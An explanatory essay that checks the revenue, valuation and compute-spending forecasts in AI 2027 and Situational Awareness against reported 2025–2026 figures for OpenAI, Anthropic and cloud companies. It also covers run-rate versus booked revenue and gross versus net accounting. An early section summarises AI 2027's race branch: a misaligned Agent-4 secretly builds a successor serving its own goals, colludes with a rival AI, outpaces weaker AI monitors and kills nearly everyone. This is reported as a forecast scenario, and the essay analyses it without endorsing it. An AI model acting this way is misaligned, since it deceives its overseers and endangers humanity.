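# Forecast AI company revenues, valuations and capital spending compared with 2025–2026 outcomes

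## Why AI takeover scenarios forecast money

An AI takeover scenario is a detailed story about how advanced AI systems could escape human control and end up in charge. Rapid takeoff forecasts are similar, but they describe AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short period, perhaps a year or less, whether or not humans lose control. The more detailed examples of both begin in the near future, among companies and data centers, and include dollar figures for the first few years. They forecast the leading AI company's revenue, valuation and chip costs, and sometimes the rise of the stock market. Readers can't yet check predictions about 2030, but they can compare the 2025 and 2026 figures with numbers that AI companies and their suppliers report or leak.

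### AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

The best known of these forecasts is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published that April by the AI Futures Project, a small group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its coauthor Eli Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions, and Romeo Dean modeled the computing power. The scenario follows a fictional company month by month as it trains a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each better than the last at AI research. In March 2027 Agent-3 can do anything the best human programmers can, faster and more cheaply. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to train into it, and the staff find worrying but circumstantial evidence of this.

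*AI 2027* then splits into a "slowdown" branch, in which humans stay in control, and a "race" branch. In the race branch, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind. Agent-4 secretly builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030, an AI the two designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people), but their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 might unfold up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

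Leopold Aschenbrenner had published his own forecast, *Situational Awareness*, ten months earlier, in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then fit a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less, and that the US government would start some kind of AGI project of its own by 2027 or 2028. He warns that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people and that failure could easily be catastrophic, but he doesn't describe a takeover. OpenAI had fired him that April. He says it was because he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He launched the essay together with an investment fund for AGI, which had become a $1.5 billion hedge fund by the time Fortune (2025)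 profiled him, so he stood to gain if investors believed his money forecasts.

### From money to takeover

AI 2027 is based on the idea that once AI takes over AI research, its abilities will increase sharply and dangers to humanity will follow, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Money matters several steps earlier because it pays for computing power, or compute.

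Training an AI model and running it for users both take enormous numbers of specialized chips, which need buildings, cooling and electricity. Goldman Sachs counts millions of processors and hundreds of thousands of kilometers of cabling, with power demands that rival those of midsize countries. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI chips, measured in processing power, to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027, and the leading company's share of that stock to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year. Together, these would increase the leader's compute about 3.4 times a year. The computing power each dollar buys would also grow by a factor of around 1.4 a year, so the company's bill would grow roughly 2.4 times a year.

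Dean expects the money for this to come mostly from customers, and from investors to the extent that they believe in the customers. He expects Amazon to build aggressively because Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, keeps renting from it. He expects Meta's share of the world's compute to slip because its mostly open-source models earn too little to justify the same buildout. He attributes Anthropic's smaller fleet in 2024 to lower revenue and fewer users, which limited its access to capital. Elon Musk's xAI is a partial exception because its growth depends on its owner's backing as well as its sales. In Dean's forecast, the leading company starts building its own data centers only when its annual sales reach tens of billions of dollars.

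In his chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner calls the AI boom "investment-led" because a company must order chips, build a cluster (the linked mass of chips that trains a model) and train the model before it has anything to sell. He estimates that the cluster behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost about $500 million. The often-quoted $100 million covers only a few months' rent on the chips, and nobody who wants one of the largest clusters in the world can rent it for just three months. The billions in annual revenue that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly earned afterwards would have paid for the cluster. As long as each order of chips pays off like that, he expects investors to fund an order ten times larger before the revenue arrives. If he is right, disappointing sales would slow the spending only once investors were no longer willing to wait.

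Dean also guesses how AI companies divide their compute, though he calls this part exploratory. He estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 40% of its compute for training, a third for serving customers, 4% for research experiments and 1% for AI that helped its own researchers. By the last quarter of 2027, he expects the leading company to use most of its customer-funded compute to make better AI, with 35% of the total going to experiments, 6% to AI researchers and 13% to serving customers.

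AI research uplift is how much faster AI research goes because researchers use AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues call this the "AI R&D progress multiplier" and count only improvements in methods, not extra chips. An uplift of 1.5 means that a company with AI assistance makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. In the scenario, the uplift is 1.5 in early 2026, then 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Methods account for only about half of ordinary AI progress and more compute accounts for the rest, so the tenfold uplift in June makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

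Compute still matters when researchers are no longer scarce. In September 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each already better than any human researcher and thinking about 50 times as fast, but the work speeds up only 50-fold because experiments have to wait for chips. Aschenbrenner similarly argues in his chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* that research effort and compute for experiments each need the other. He imagines something like 100 million automated researchers, a million times the present effort, and expects them to make progress about ten times faster. The best objection he has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers don't contribute more to progress at the leading labs if more research effort speeds things up so much. One likely answer is that they lack the chips. If so, money matters even more to the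 story than Aschenbrenner allows, and the resulting intelligence explosion is smaller.

The takeover in AI 2027 depends on this speed-up. Agent-4 arrives only six months after the first superhuman programmer. By then the humans can barely follow the research, the AIs that monitor Agent-4 are weaker than it is, and a committee has to decide within weeks on evidence that would normally take years to sort out. If research moved at its ordinary speed, the staff who suspect Agent-4 would have far more time to check their suspicions.

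The scenario depends on money because without it there is no compute and no speed-up. Revenue is also a sign of AI progress, since customers pay for work that AI can actually do, and *AI 2027* uses it that way too. The scenario's web page has a dashboard that updates as the reader scrolls, as the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2027* pointed out, and revenue is among the figures on it. Revenue becomes a worse sign in the scenario's 2027, when the fictional company keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research and sells the public a cheaper model. Outsiders can then learn less and less about its best AI from what it earns. People disagree about how much they can learn from revenue even before that point.

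### Which company OpenBrain is

Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast revenue for OpenBrain, a company they invented to avoid singling out any existing firm. They imagine its competitors three to nine months behind. The team told a critic that OpenBrain's revenue is roughly the largest figure among OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and the others, counting only the AI business for Google. The forecast is therefore not specific to OpenAI, although the names are similar and Dean extrapolates from OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 sales and assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI is in the lead in 2027.

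Google's figure has to be limited to AI sales. Large technology companies were already taking in roughly $100 billion to $300 billion a year when Aschenbrenner wrote, so Google's total sales would have met the forecast before it sold any AI. Aschenbrenner's revenue milestone, a $100 billion annual pace by about 2026, needed the same limit because it was for AI products at a company such as Google or Microsoft. The AI 2027 forecast uses the largest figure for any company, which makes it easier to meet than a forecast for a named company. OpenBrain is the leader in ability, measured by research uplift, and the team acknowledged that the company with the best AI for research may not have the most sales.

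### The financial terms

Companies and journalists use several measures of money that sound alike and can differ by tens of billions of dollars for the same firm.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized revenue | Sales that a company books under accounting rules for a past period | OpenAI's sales for the calendar year 2024, around $4 billion in Dean's figures |
| Run rate, or annualized revenue | Recent sales scaled up to a full year | Sales of $1 billion in one month make a run rate of $12 billion |
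| Valuation | The price of a whole company implied by its latest share sale, or its market value once listed | Investors who pay $10 billion for 5% of a company value it at $200 billion |
| Capital spending, or capex | Money spent in a period on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centers | The $100 billion that Amazon announced for 2025 |
| Cost of ownership of active compute | What all the AI hardware and data centers in use have cost, as a running total | Three years of buying at $50 billion a year, with everything still in use, make $150 billion |
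| Hyperscalers | The largest cloud and data-center operators: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, often with Oracle | Amazon, which supplies chips on which Anthropic trains Claude |

The most confusion comes from mixing up run rate and recognized revenue. A company whose monthly sales climb steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December recognizes $18 billion in revenue for the year, but its December run rate is $24 billion. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them is wider when a company grows faster.

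Capital spending figures are misleading for a different reason, because a hyperscaler's total includes much spending unrelated to AI. Dean estimates that only a third of Amazon's $78 billion in 2024 went to AI servers. The AI 2027 dashboard's "capital expenditure" label is also misleading, because the figure is the running total, the cost of ownership of active compute.

Money also circulates among these companies. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the revenue run rate of its Trainium chips in the billions of dollars, and S&P Global (2026) attributed this largely to Anthropic's commitment to use 500,000 of them to train Claude. Amazon's capital spending provides compute for Anthropic, and part of what Anthropic raises or earns returns to Amazon as revenue.

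### What a check on the money could show

Kokotajlo and colleagues made the predictions in *AI 2027*, including those about money, concrete so that others could see years later who was right. They considered their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, since these mostly extend existing trends in compute, methods and test scores. From 2027 on, AI's own contribution to research bends the trends upward and their uncertainty grows. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project measured how fast AI was moving relative to the scenario using a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

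If revenue arrives later than the scenario forecasts, AI companies can buy less compute and the speed-up comes later, unless investors make up the difference. Revenue and investment that arrive on time would be harder to interpret. They would mean that customers and investors paid for the early steps about when forecast, before the speed-up had done much. But Aschenbrenner cites earlier booms to argue that spending on this scale is feasible, including the nearly $1 trillion (in today's dollars) that telecom companies put into internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001, and British railway investment in the 1840s that came to about 40% of a year's GDP. Investors funded those booms even though neither technology went on to design its own successors, so heavy investment in AI isn't enough to show that AI will.

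## What the scenarios predicted, in dollars and dates

To check a scenario's money forecasts, a reader first has to extract them from the story, most simply by listing each one in a table row with its quantity, unit, date, value and place in the text. The unit causes the most trouble, because "revenue" can mean a year's sales or the current pace of sales, and "spending" can mean one company's or the whole world's. The place matters because *AI 2027* spreads its figures over the main story, the footnotes, a dashboard and a supplement on compute, and they are not always consistent.

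The table below lists the forecasts that were not already true when the scenario came out and that have at least a rough real-world counterpart. It leaves out, for example, what OpenBrain pays people in January 2027 to record themselves solving long tasks. A footnote puts that cost at about $4 billion a year (20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour), but AI companies don't normally report the expense, so nobody could check it. The table also leaves out the forecast that the best agents of mid-2025 would cost hundreds of dollars a month, because OpenAI's top plan already cost $200 and the coding agent Devin $500 when the scenario came out.

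| Quantity | Unit | Date | Value | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | Sales in a calendar year | 2025, 2026, 2027 | $14 billion, $45 billion, $140 billion | Dean, industry metrics |
| Leading company's revenue | Sales in a calendar year | 2026 | $35 billion | *AI 2027*, dashboard for late 2026 |
| Leading company's revenue | Run rate | End of 2025 | $18 billion | *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* |
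| Leading company's revenue | Run rate | End of 2026 | $50 billion | Dean, compute distribution |
| Leading company's revenue | Run rate | End of 2026 | $55 billion | *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* |
| Leading company's compute costs | Cost in a calendar year | 2025, 2026, 2027 | $16 billion, $40 billion, $100 billion | Dean, industry metrics |
| Leading company's valuation | Price of the whole company | June 2025 | $500 billion | *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* |
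| Leading company's valuation | Price of the whole company | End of 2025 | $1 trillion | *AI 2027*, footnote |
| Leading company's valuation | Price of the whole company | End of 2026 | $2.5 trillion | *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* |
| AI data centers, worldwide | Spending in a calendar year | 2025, 2026, 2027 | $400 billion, $600 billion, $1 trillion | Dean, compute production |
| AI compute in use, worldwide | Running total | Late 2026 | $1 trillion | *AI 2027*, dashboard |
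| OpenBrain's compute in use | Running total | Late 2025, late 2026 | $100 billion, $200 billion | *AI 2027*, footnote and dashboard |
| Stock market | Rise over the year | 2026 | 30% | *AI 2027*, main text |
| AI investment | Spending in a calendar year | 2026, 2027 | About $500 billion, over $1 trillion | Aschenbrenner |
| A big technology company's AI revenue | Run rate | Around mid-2026 | $100 billion | Aschenbrenner |

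In early 2026, the AI Futures Project restated several of its own figures in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The post has OpenBrain reaching a run rate of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion "by 2026". That must mean the end of 2026 rather than the start, because OpenBrain's run rate was only $18 billion at the end of 2025 and its valuation was $1 trillion.

The stock market prediction is the vaguest. It doesn't name an index or give an exact end date, though it appears in a chapter on late 2026. It also names OpenBrain first among the companies leading the rise, which seems to imply that its shares are publicly traded by then.

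### Running totals and yearly spending

The table lists $1 trillion four times, as OpenBrain's valuation at the end of 2025, the cost of all AI compute in use in 2026, the world's AI data-center spending in 2027, and Aschenbrenner's figure for AI investment in 2027. Only the last two measure roughly the same thing.

The second of these is the easiest to misread. The late-2026 dashboard labels the $1 trillion "Global AI capex", although the figure is the cost of ownership of active compute. It is a running total, which can be confirmed from Dean's numbers. Multiplying the AI chips he expects manufacturers to make in each year from 2023 to 2026 by his cost per chip gives about $1.1 trillion, and he assumes that chips stay usable for roughly four years, so all of them would still be running. His forecast for spending in 2026 alone is $600 billion, so reading the heading literally would overstate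 it by two-thirds.

The $200 billion of "capital expenditure" for OpenBrain is mostly what other companies spent on its behalf. A footnote in *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain's network of data centers in late 2025 as having "$100B spent so far", with construction underway to at least double that through 2026. OpenBrain can't have paid most of this itself, since its whole compute bill for 2025 is $16 billion. Dean expects the leading company to rent from firms such as Microsoft until late 2026, then spend about $90 billion on its own data centers by the end of 2027. The yearly compute bill is therefore a better figure to check than the $200 billion.

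Dean gives two sets of figures for the compute bill. His section on industry metrics has $16 billion for 2025, $40 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027. His section on how companies use their compute has $12.5 billion for 2025, $30 billion for 2026 and quarterly figures for 2027 that add up to $120 billion. He describes the industry metrics as informed and the compute-use section as a best guess, not an informed forecast, so the first set is the better one to compare with outcomes.

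According to the scenario's footnote, yearly data-center spending doubles to reach $400 billion in 2025, but Dean puts 2024 spending at $270 billion, which would mean an increase of only about 50%. Both sources give the same 2025 figure, so only that figure can be scored.

Dean's figure covers worldwide spending on AI data centers, including chips, buildings, power and cooling, and excludes companies' other spending. Hyperscalers report their total capital spending instead. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had announced plans to spend $320 billion in 2025, and Dean expected only $183 billion of it to go to AI servers, with another $30 billion from xAI. He expected the AI share to rise at all four companies, for example from 33% to 48% at Amazon. Total hyperscaler capital spending of $400 billion would therefore not be enough to show that his forecast had come true.

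Dean's spending forecast also rests on different evidence from his revenue forecast. He started from the supply of chips, especially TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging (joining processors to memory) and the output of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. He expected these to limit chip production to growing about 1.65 times a year, while each unit of chip area became about 1.35 times as powerful each year. He considered this part of the supplement relatively independent of the scenario's story, but called his revenue and cost figures for the leading company "far more conditional" on the rapid AI progress that the scenario describes.

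### Several figures for 2026 revenue

OpenBrain's 2026 revenue is probably the most useful number in the scenario, because it can now be compared with most of a year of real sales. It is also the most confusing, because the sources give different figures. The main page gives $35 billion for the year, while Dean's supplement gives $45 billion. For annualized revenue at the end of the year, Dean's supplement gives $50 billion and the authors' grading post gives $55 billion.

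The two run rates are close enough to treat as one forecast, but the two yearly revenue figures are not. If OpenBrain's run rate rose steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion during 2026, it would book roughly $35 billion over the year, which matches the main page. Dean's yearly figure of $45 billion doesn't fit his own run rate of $50 billion. Both could be true only if OpenBrain started 2026 at a run rate of about $40 billion and then barely grew, but the same forecast has its sales more than tripling from 2025 to 2026. At that growth rate, a company that booked $45 billion in a year would end it at a run rate of around $75 billion. The $45 billion is therefore a much harder target than it looks next to the other three figures.

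The difference also affects who pays for OpenBrain's compute, which costs $40 billion in 2026. If OpenBrain sells $45 billion, its customers can cover the whole bill, as Dean mostly expects. If it sells $35 billion, investors have to provide at least $5 billion for compute, plus money to pay staff.

It is unclear whether the $35 billion is the original figure or a later correction. The main page has changed since April 2025. It has dated notes from July, November and December of that year, including one about a mistake in a graph, but at least one edit was made without a note. In the PDF edition, the Defense Department quietly begins contracting OpenBrain in late 2026, whereas on the web page, as it stood in July 2026, the department is scaling up its contracts. No note mentions the revenue panel, which showed $35 billion in both July and August 2026.

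The $55 billion run rate is the best single target for scoring the end of 2026. The authors use it, and it is consistent with the $35 billion for the calendar year. The $45 billion is comparable only with a full year's sales.

### Where the revenue forecast came from

Dean based his forecast on OpenAI's revenue, which grew by a factor of four, from $1 billion in 2023 to around $4 billion in 2024. Starting from that single growth rate, he assumed growth would slow gradually, to a factor of 3.5 in 2025, 3.2 in 2026 and 3.1 in 2027. Growth usually slows much more as companies get larger, but Dean expected OpenBrain's revenue to keep growing quickly because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would attract customers willing to pay high prices for what he calls "drop in remote workers".

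He derived the cost line from the company's growth in compute, which gave an increase of roughly 2.4 times a year. To check past growth, he compared OpenAI's reported compute costs of $5.4 billion in 2024 with an estimate for 2022, and mistakenly calculated an increase of 11 to 22 times a year. That is the increase over the whole two years. The annual increase is about 3 to 5 times, which is much closer to his forecast and makes it look less like a sudden slowdown.

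OpenBrain's revenue falls $2 billion short of its compute bill in 2025 but exceeds it by $40 billion in 2027. The forecast also gives OpenBrain enough chips to serve all these customers. Dean forecasts that compute for outside users will grow from the equivalent of 75,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip, in 2024 to 2 million in 2027, which is about 27 times as much compute for 35 times the revenue.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also helped write the scenario's forecast of when superhuman programmers would arrive, provided the other support for the revenue line. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) examined how OpenAI could grow from a run rate of about $7 billion to $100 billion by the middle of 2027, partly by looking at how quickly earlier companies had grown. Microsoft took 28 years to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11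 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 6. FutureSearch estimated that the record was falling by about 40% per decade, so OpenAI would be the fastest ever if it took four years, but still on trend.

I don't think this trend can bear much weight.

 Every company in it reached $100 billion, so it can't show how many of the companies that pass $1 billion ever get there.

The rest of the answer was a breakdown of where the money might come from.

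| Source of revenue | Run rate in 2025 | Run rate in June 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8 times |
| Tools that assist office workers | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6 times |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125 times |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3 times |

FutureSearch's text gives a total of $99 billion, slightly more than the sum of the rows. Two-thirds of either total comes from agents, a business that barely existed in early 2025. The agents would work as assistants, customer service staff, analysts, programmers and researchers. OpenAI had reportedly discussed charging $2,000 a month for a basic agent and $20,000 for one that could do PhD-level research. Reaching the forecast agent revenue would require about 2.6 million agents at the lower price or about 260,000 at the higher one.

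Even this path doesn't quite reach Dean's $140 billion for all of 2027. A company with annualized revenue of $100 billion in June, tripling every year, would book only a little over $100 billion in that calendar year. To reach Dean's figure, sales would have to speed up in the second half, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap model that is better than OpenBrain's typical employee. By October, the dashboard shows annualized revenue of $191 billion and a company valuation of $8 trillion.

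### Median or conditional

A median forecast is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A conditional forecast describes what would happen if something else happened first. Readers could easily take the revenue figures in *AI 2027* for median forecasts, and this led to an argument within days of publication.

In *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Randaly (2025) called the $140 billion implausible because OpenAI's own forecast didn't pass $125 billion until 2029. Dean replied that the scenario was a "modal" forecast, a plausible story on the faster side of what the team expected. Given the AI progress in the scenario, he thought $140 billion might even be conservative. If Randaly meant only that $140 billion was a poor median forecast with no conditions attached, Dean thought they all agreed.

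Randaly was willing to assume the scenario's progress in AI, but still doubted that better AI would turn into sales as quickly as the scenario required. OpenBrain leads its competitors by only three to nine months, and large companies often take longer than that to close a software contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The managers who choose the software often can't judge its quality and won't use it themselves, so the best product doesn't necessarily win. Randaly also found that FutureSearch had assumed 27 million paying ChatGPT subscribers in April 2025, when the real number was 20 million. Dean answered that the exact breakdown mattered less than the general point that plausible prices and subscriber numbers could multiply to $100 billion, and that OpenBrain wouldn't need a monopoly.

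Randaly's point about sales is the stronger one for 2027, because the scenario leaves customers only a few months to adopt each new model. It matters less for the earlier years, when the forecast mostly continues growth that had already begun.

FutureSearch's own median forecast shows how much the condition matters. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (May 2025) forecast a run rate of $39 billion for OpenAI by mid-2027, with an 80% chance that it would fall between $11 billion and $70 billion. FutureSearch had worked out the path to $100 billion, but this range gave OpenAI less than a 10% chance of reaching it by then. Agents bring in only $3.7 billion in the median forecast, mostly from 1.1 million people paying $200 a month for assistants, and OpenAI sells no AI programmers or researchers. The two forecasts differ by about $59 billion in agent revenue, more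 than the difference between their totals.

Others at the company were just as cautious. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) wrote that Dean's supplement "speculate[s]" that the leading company will reach $100 billion, and that they had described the most likely way this could happen. They expected the scenario's events to come much later, if at all. They also doubted that many AI companies would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use, since OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue. Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim* gave a 90% interval of roughly $10 billion to $90 billion for OpenAI's 2027 revenue, and Dean's $140 billion is above that range too.

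These forecasts were for OpenAI, while OpenBrain is whichever company leads, so the comparison is a little unfair to Dean. A bigger problem is that conditional forecasts are hard to score. If revenue in 2027 falls short and AI hasn't automated research, Dean can fairly reply that his condition wasn't met. But the team didn't consider that condition remote. Lifland told Randaly that each author gave at least a 20% chance of superhuman programmers by 2027, and that Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%.

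The excuse is much weaker for 2025 and 2026. The forecasts for those years mostly extend existing trends, and the research uplift in the story is still only 1.9 at the end of 2026, when the story's AI is useful but hasn't transformed the economy. It is reasonable to score the 2025 and 2026 figures as ordinary forecasts and consider the condition only for 2027.

### The forecasts in Situational Awareness

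Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, and his table of trends lists about $500 billion for 2026. Both figures are close to Dean's for data centers, although "AI investment" is a looser category.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast is much more aggressive. OpenAI's run rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024, and he assumed it would reach $10 billion in early 2025. If revenue kept doubling every six months, he estimated, a big technology company would reach $100 billion from AI in the middle of 2026. At that pace, $10 billion in January 2025 would become $100 billion around September 2026, so it seems fair to give him until the end of that year.

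He supported the extrapolation with a quick calculation, as FutureSearch later did. Microsoft Office had around 350 million paid subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would earn about $140 billion a year. The calculation shows that there are enough customers, but not that a third of them would pay several times the price of Office for an add-on.

Aschenbrenner's $100 billion milestone and Dean's forecast of a $50 billion to $55 billion run rate can't both be right for 2026. OpenBrain could be Google, so if Google's AI revenue had reached $100 billion by the end of the year, Dean's forecast would have been far too low.

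## Choosing the revenue figure to compare

OpenBrain's revenue forecasts for 2026 and the real figures both come in two units. By September 30, 2026, Anthropic had booked $33.24 billion in revenue since January, including $16.96 billion in the last three months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months at $35 billion. Its run rate on the same day was about $71 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. All of these figures are correct, but an assessor who doesn't check the unit can double or halve a company's score.

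### A year's sales or the current pace

If a company grows steadily, its growth and its year-end run rate are enough to estimate what it booked over the year. Suppose the run rate multiplies by a factor g during the year and ends at R. It must have started at R/g, and if it rose by the same percentage every month, it followed an exponential curve between the two. The year's revenue is the average height of that curve:

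annual revenue = R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A company whose run rate doubles during the year books 72% of its year-end run rate as revenue. That share is 61% if the run rate triples and 39% if it grows tenfold.

For OpenBrain's rise from $18 billion to $55 billion during 2026, g is about 3.06 and its logarithm is about 1.12. The fraction is 0.67 divided by 1.12, or 0.60, which gives about $33 billion for the year. If sales rose by the same dollar amount each month instead of the same percentage, the total would be $36.5 billion. The dashboard's $35 billion is between the two.

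The table gives the 2026 forecasts in both units, and "about" marks a conversion. The conversion of Dean's $45 billion uses his own growth factor of 3.2. If OpenBrain started from $18 billion instead, it would need to end the year at about $91 billion. Aschenbrenner's row uses his assumption that revenue doubles every six months, and the further assumption that revenue reaches his milestone only at the end of the year.

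| Forecast for 2026 | Run rate at year end | Sales in the calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* | $55 billion | About $33 billion |
| Dean, compute distribution | $50 billion | About $31 billion |
| *AI 2027*, dashboard | About $60 billion | $35 billion |
| Dean, industry metrics | About $76 billion | $45 billion |
| Aschenbrenner | $100 billion | About $54 billion |

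The formula's accuracy depends on steady growth, which was a reasonable assumption for OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI (2025) found that OpenAI's run rate had grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year since the end of 2023. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*. The formula gives revenue of about $11.6 billion for the year from those two figures. OpenAI had expected a little over $12 billion, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025).

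Anthropic's 2025 revenue is a harder test of the formula. Its run rate grew from nearly $1 billion in December 2024 to about $9 billion a year later, which the formula converts to $3.6 billion of revenue. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). One reason for the gap is that Anthropic grew fastest early in the year. Silicon UK reported run rates of $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May, whereas steady growth would have produced $1.7 billion and $2.5 billion. Applying the formula separately to each period between these figures raises the estimate to $4.0 billion. That is still too low, so growth was probably uneven in the second half too. An error of a fifth is tolerable when converting forecasts to a common unit, but assessors should use the booked figure when they have it.

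The $9 billion and $4.59 billion figures both describe Anthropic's revenue in the same year, but $4.59 billion is what it earned over the calendar year. Comparing a forecast of calendar-year sales with the $9 billion would overstate Anthropic's revenue by almost a factor of two.

Journalists also confuse run rate with annual revenue. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's run rate was above $40 billion. Gizmodo reported this as about $40 billion "in total this year", which would already exceed the dashboard's $35 billion, although OpenAI's second-quarter sales were only about $27 billion annualized. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) reported that investors expected Anthropic's "2026 revenue" to be $100 billion to $120 billion. That range makes sense only as a run rate, because Anthropic would have to sell $67 billion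 in the fourth quarter, about four times its third-quarter sales, to reach the bottom of it.

### Sales through cloud partners

Cloud companies also sell AI models to their own customers. When a business buys Claude through its Amazon account, Amazon bills the business, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic uses gross accounting, so if the customer pays $100, it books all $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI uses net accounting for some partner sales, booking only the share it keeps.

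US accounting rules allow both. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, or only an agent for the company that does. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

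Anthropic considers itself the principal, or main provider, whereas OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when customers buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI counts only its 20% cut of those sales, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. But OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, and it reports revenue before subtracting that payment.

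Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, counts partner fees as an expense under "sales, marketing, and partnerships", so they don't reduce revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculated the fees from an earlier draft. In 2025, Anthropic sold $2.16 billion through cloud marketplaces, 47% of its revenue, and paid about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Subtracting the fees from revenue, known as net accounting, would have lowered its 2025 revenue by almost 8%.

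That agrees with the 6–10% that a person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios in September, but the fees had grown by then. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic paid its partners $2.7 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That is about a sixth of the $16.3 billion it booked. Subtracting a sixth from the $71 billion run rate of September 30 leaves about $59 billion.

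Switching accounting methods changes OpenAI's revenue much more than Anthropic's. Anthropic kept about 84 cents of each dollar that customers spent through its partners in 2025, while OpenAI counts 20 cents of each dollar spent through Azure. In *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, Albergotti (2026) reported that gross accounting would increase OpenAI's run rate by up to $8 billion. The run rate had been about $25 billion a few weeks earlier, so the increase could be almost a third.

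Net revenue is the better match for the *AI 2027* forecasts because Dean extrapolated from OpenAI's reported sales and wanted to know whether customers could pay for OpenBrain's chips. OpenBrain can't buy chips with money that a cloud company keeps. Gross revenue better measures how much customers will pay for AI, and it's the only figure Anthropic reports, so an assessor should give both.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

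The choice between gross and net revenue changed OpenAI's headline figure in autumn 2026. On September 29, Axios reported annualized revenue of almost $70 billion, up 70% since the start of July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). Reuters heard the same from a single unnamed source, and CNBC put the figure at $68 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times cited documents in which OpenAI had given its backers a figure of close to $50 billion for the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Shares in AI-related companies fell that day.

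OpenAI's lower revenue figure reflects different accounting rather than $20 billion in lost sales. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap came mainly from an attempt to produce a figure comparable with Anthropic's (*OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026). CNBC's source similarly said that the $68 billion included partners' gross revenue. The size of the gap fits this explanation, because gross accounting would turn $50 billion into about $66 billion if it still added almost a third, as it could have in the spring.

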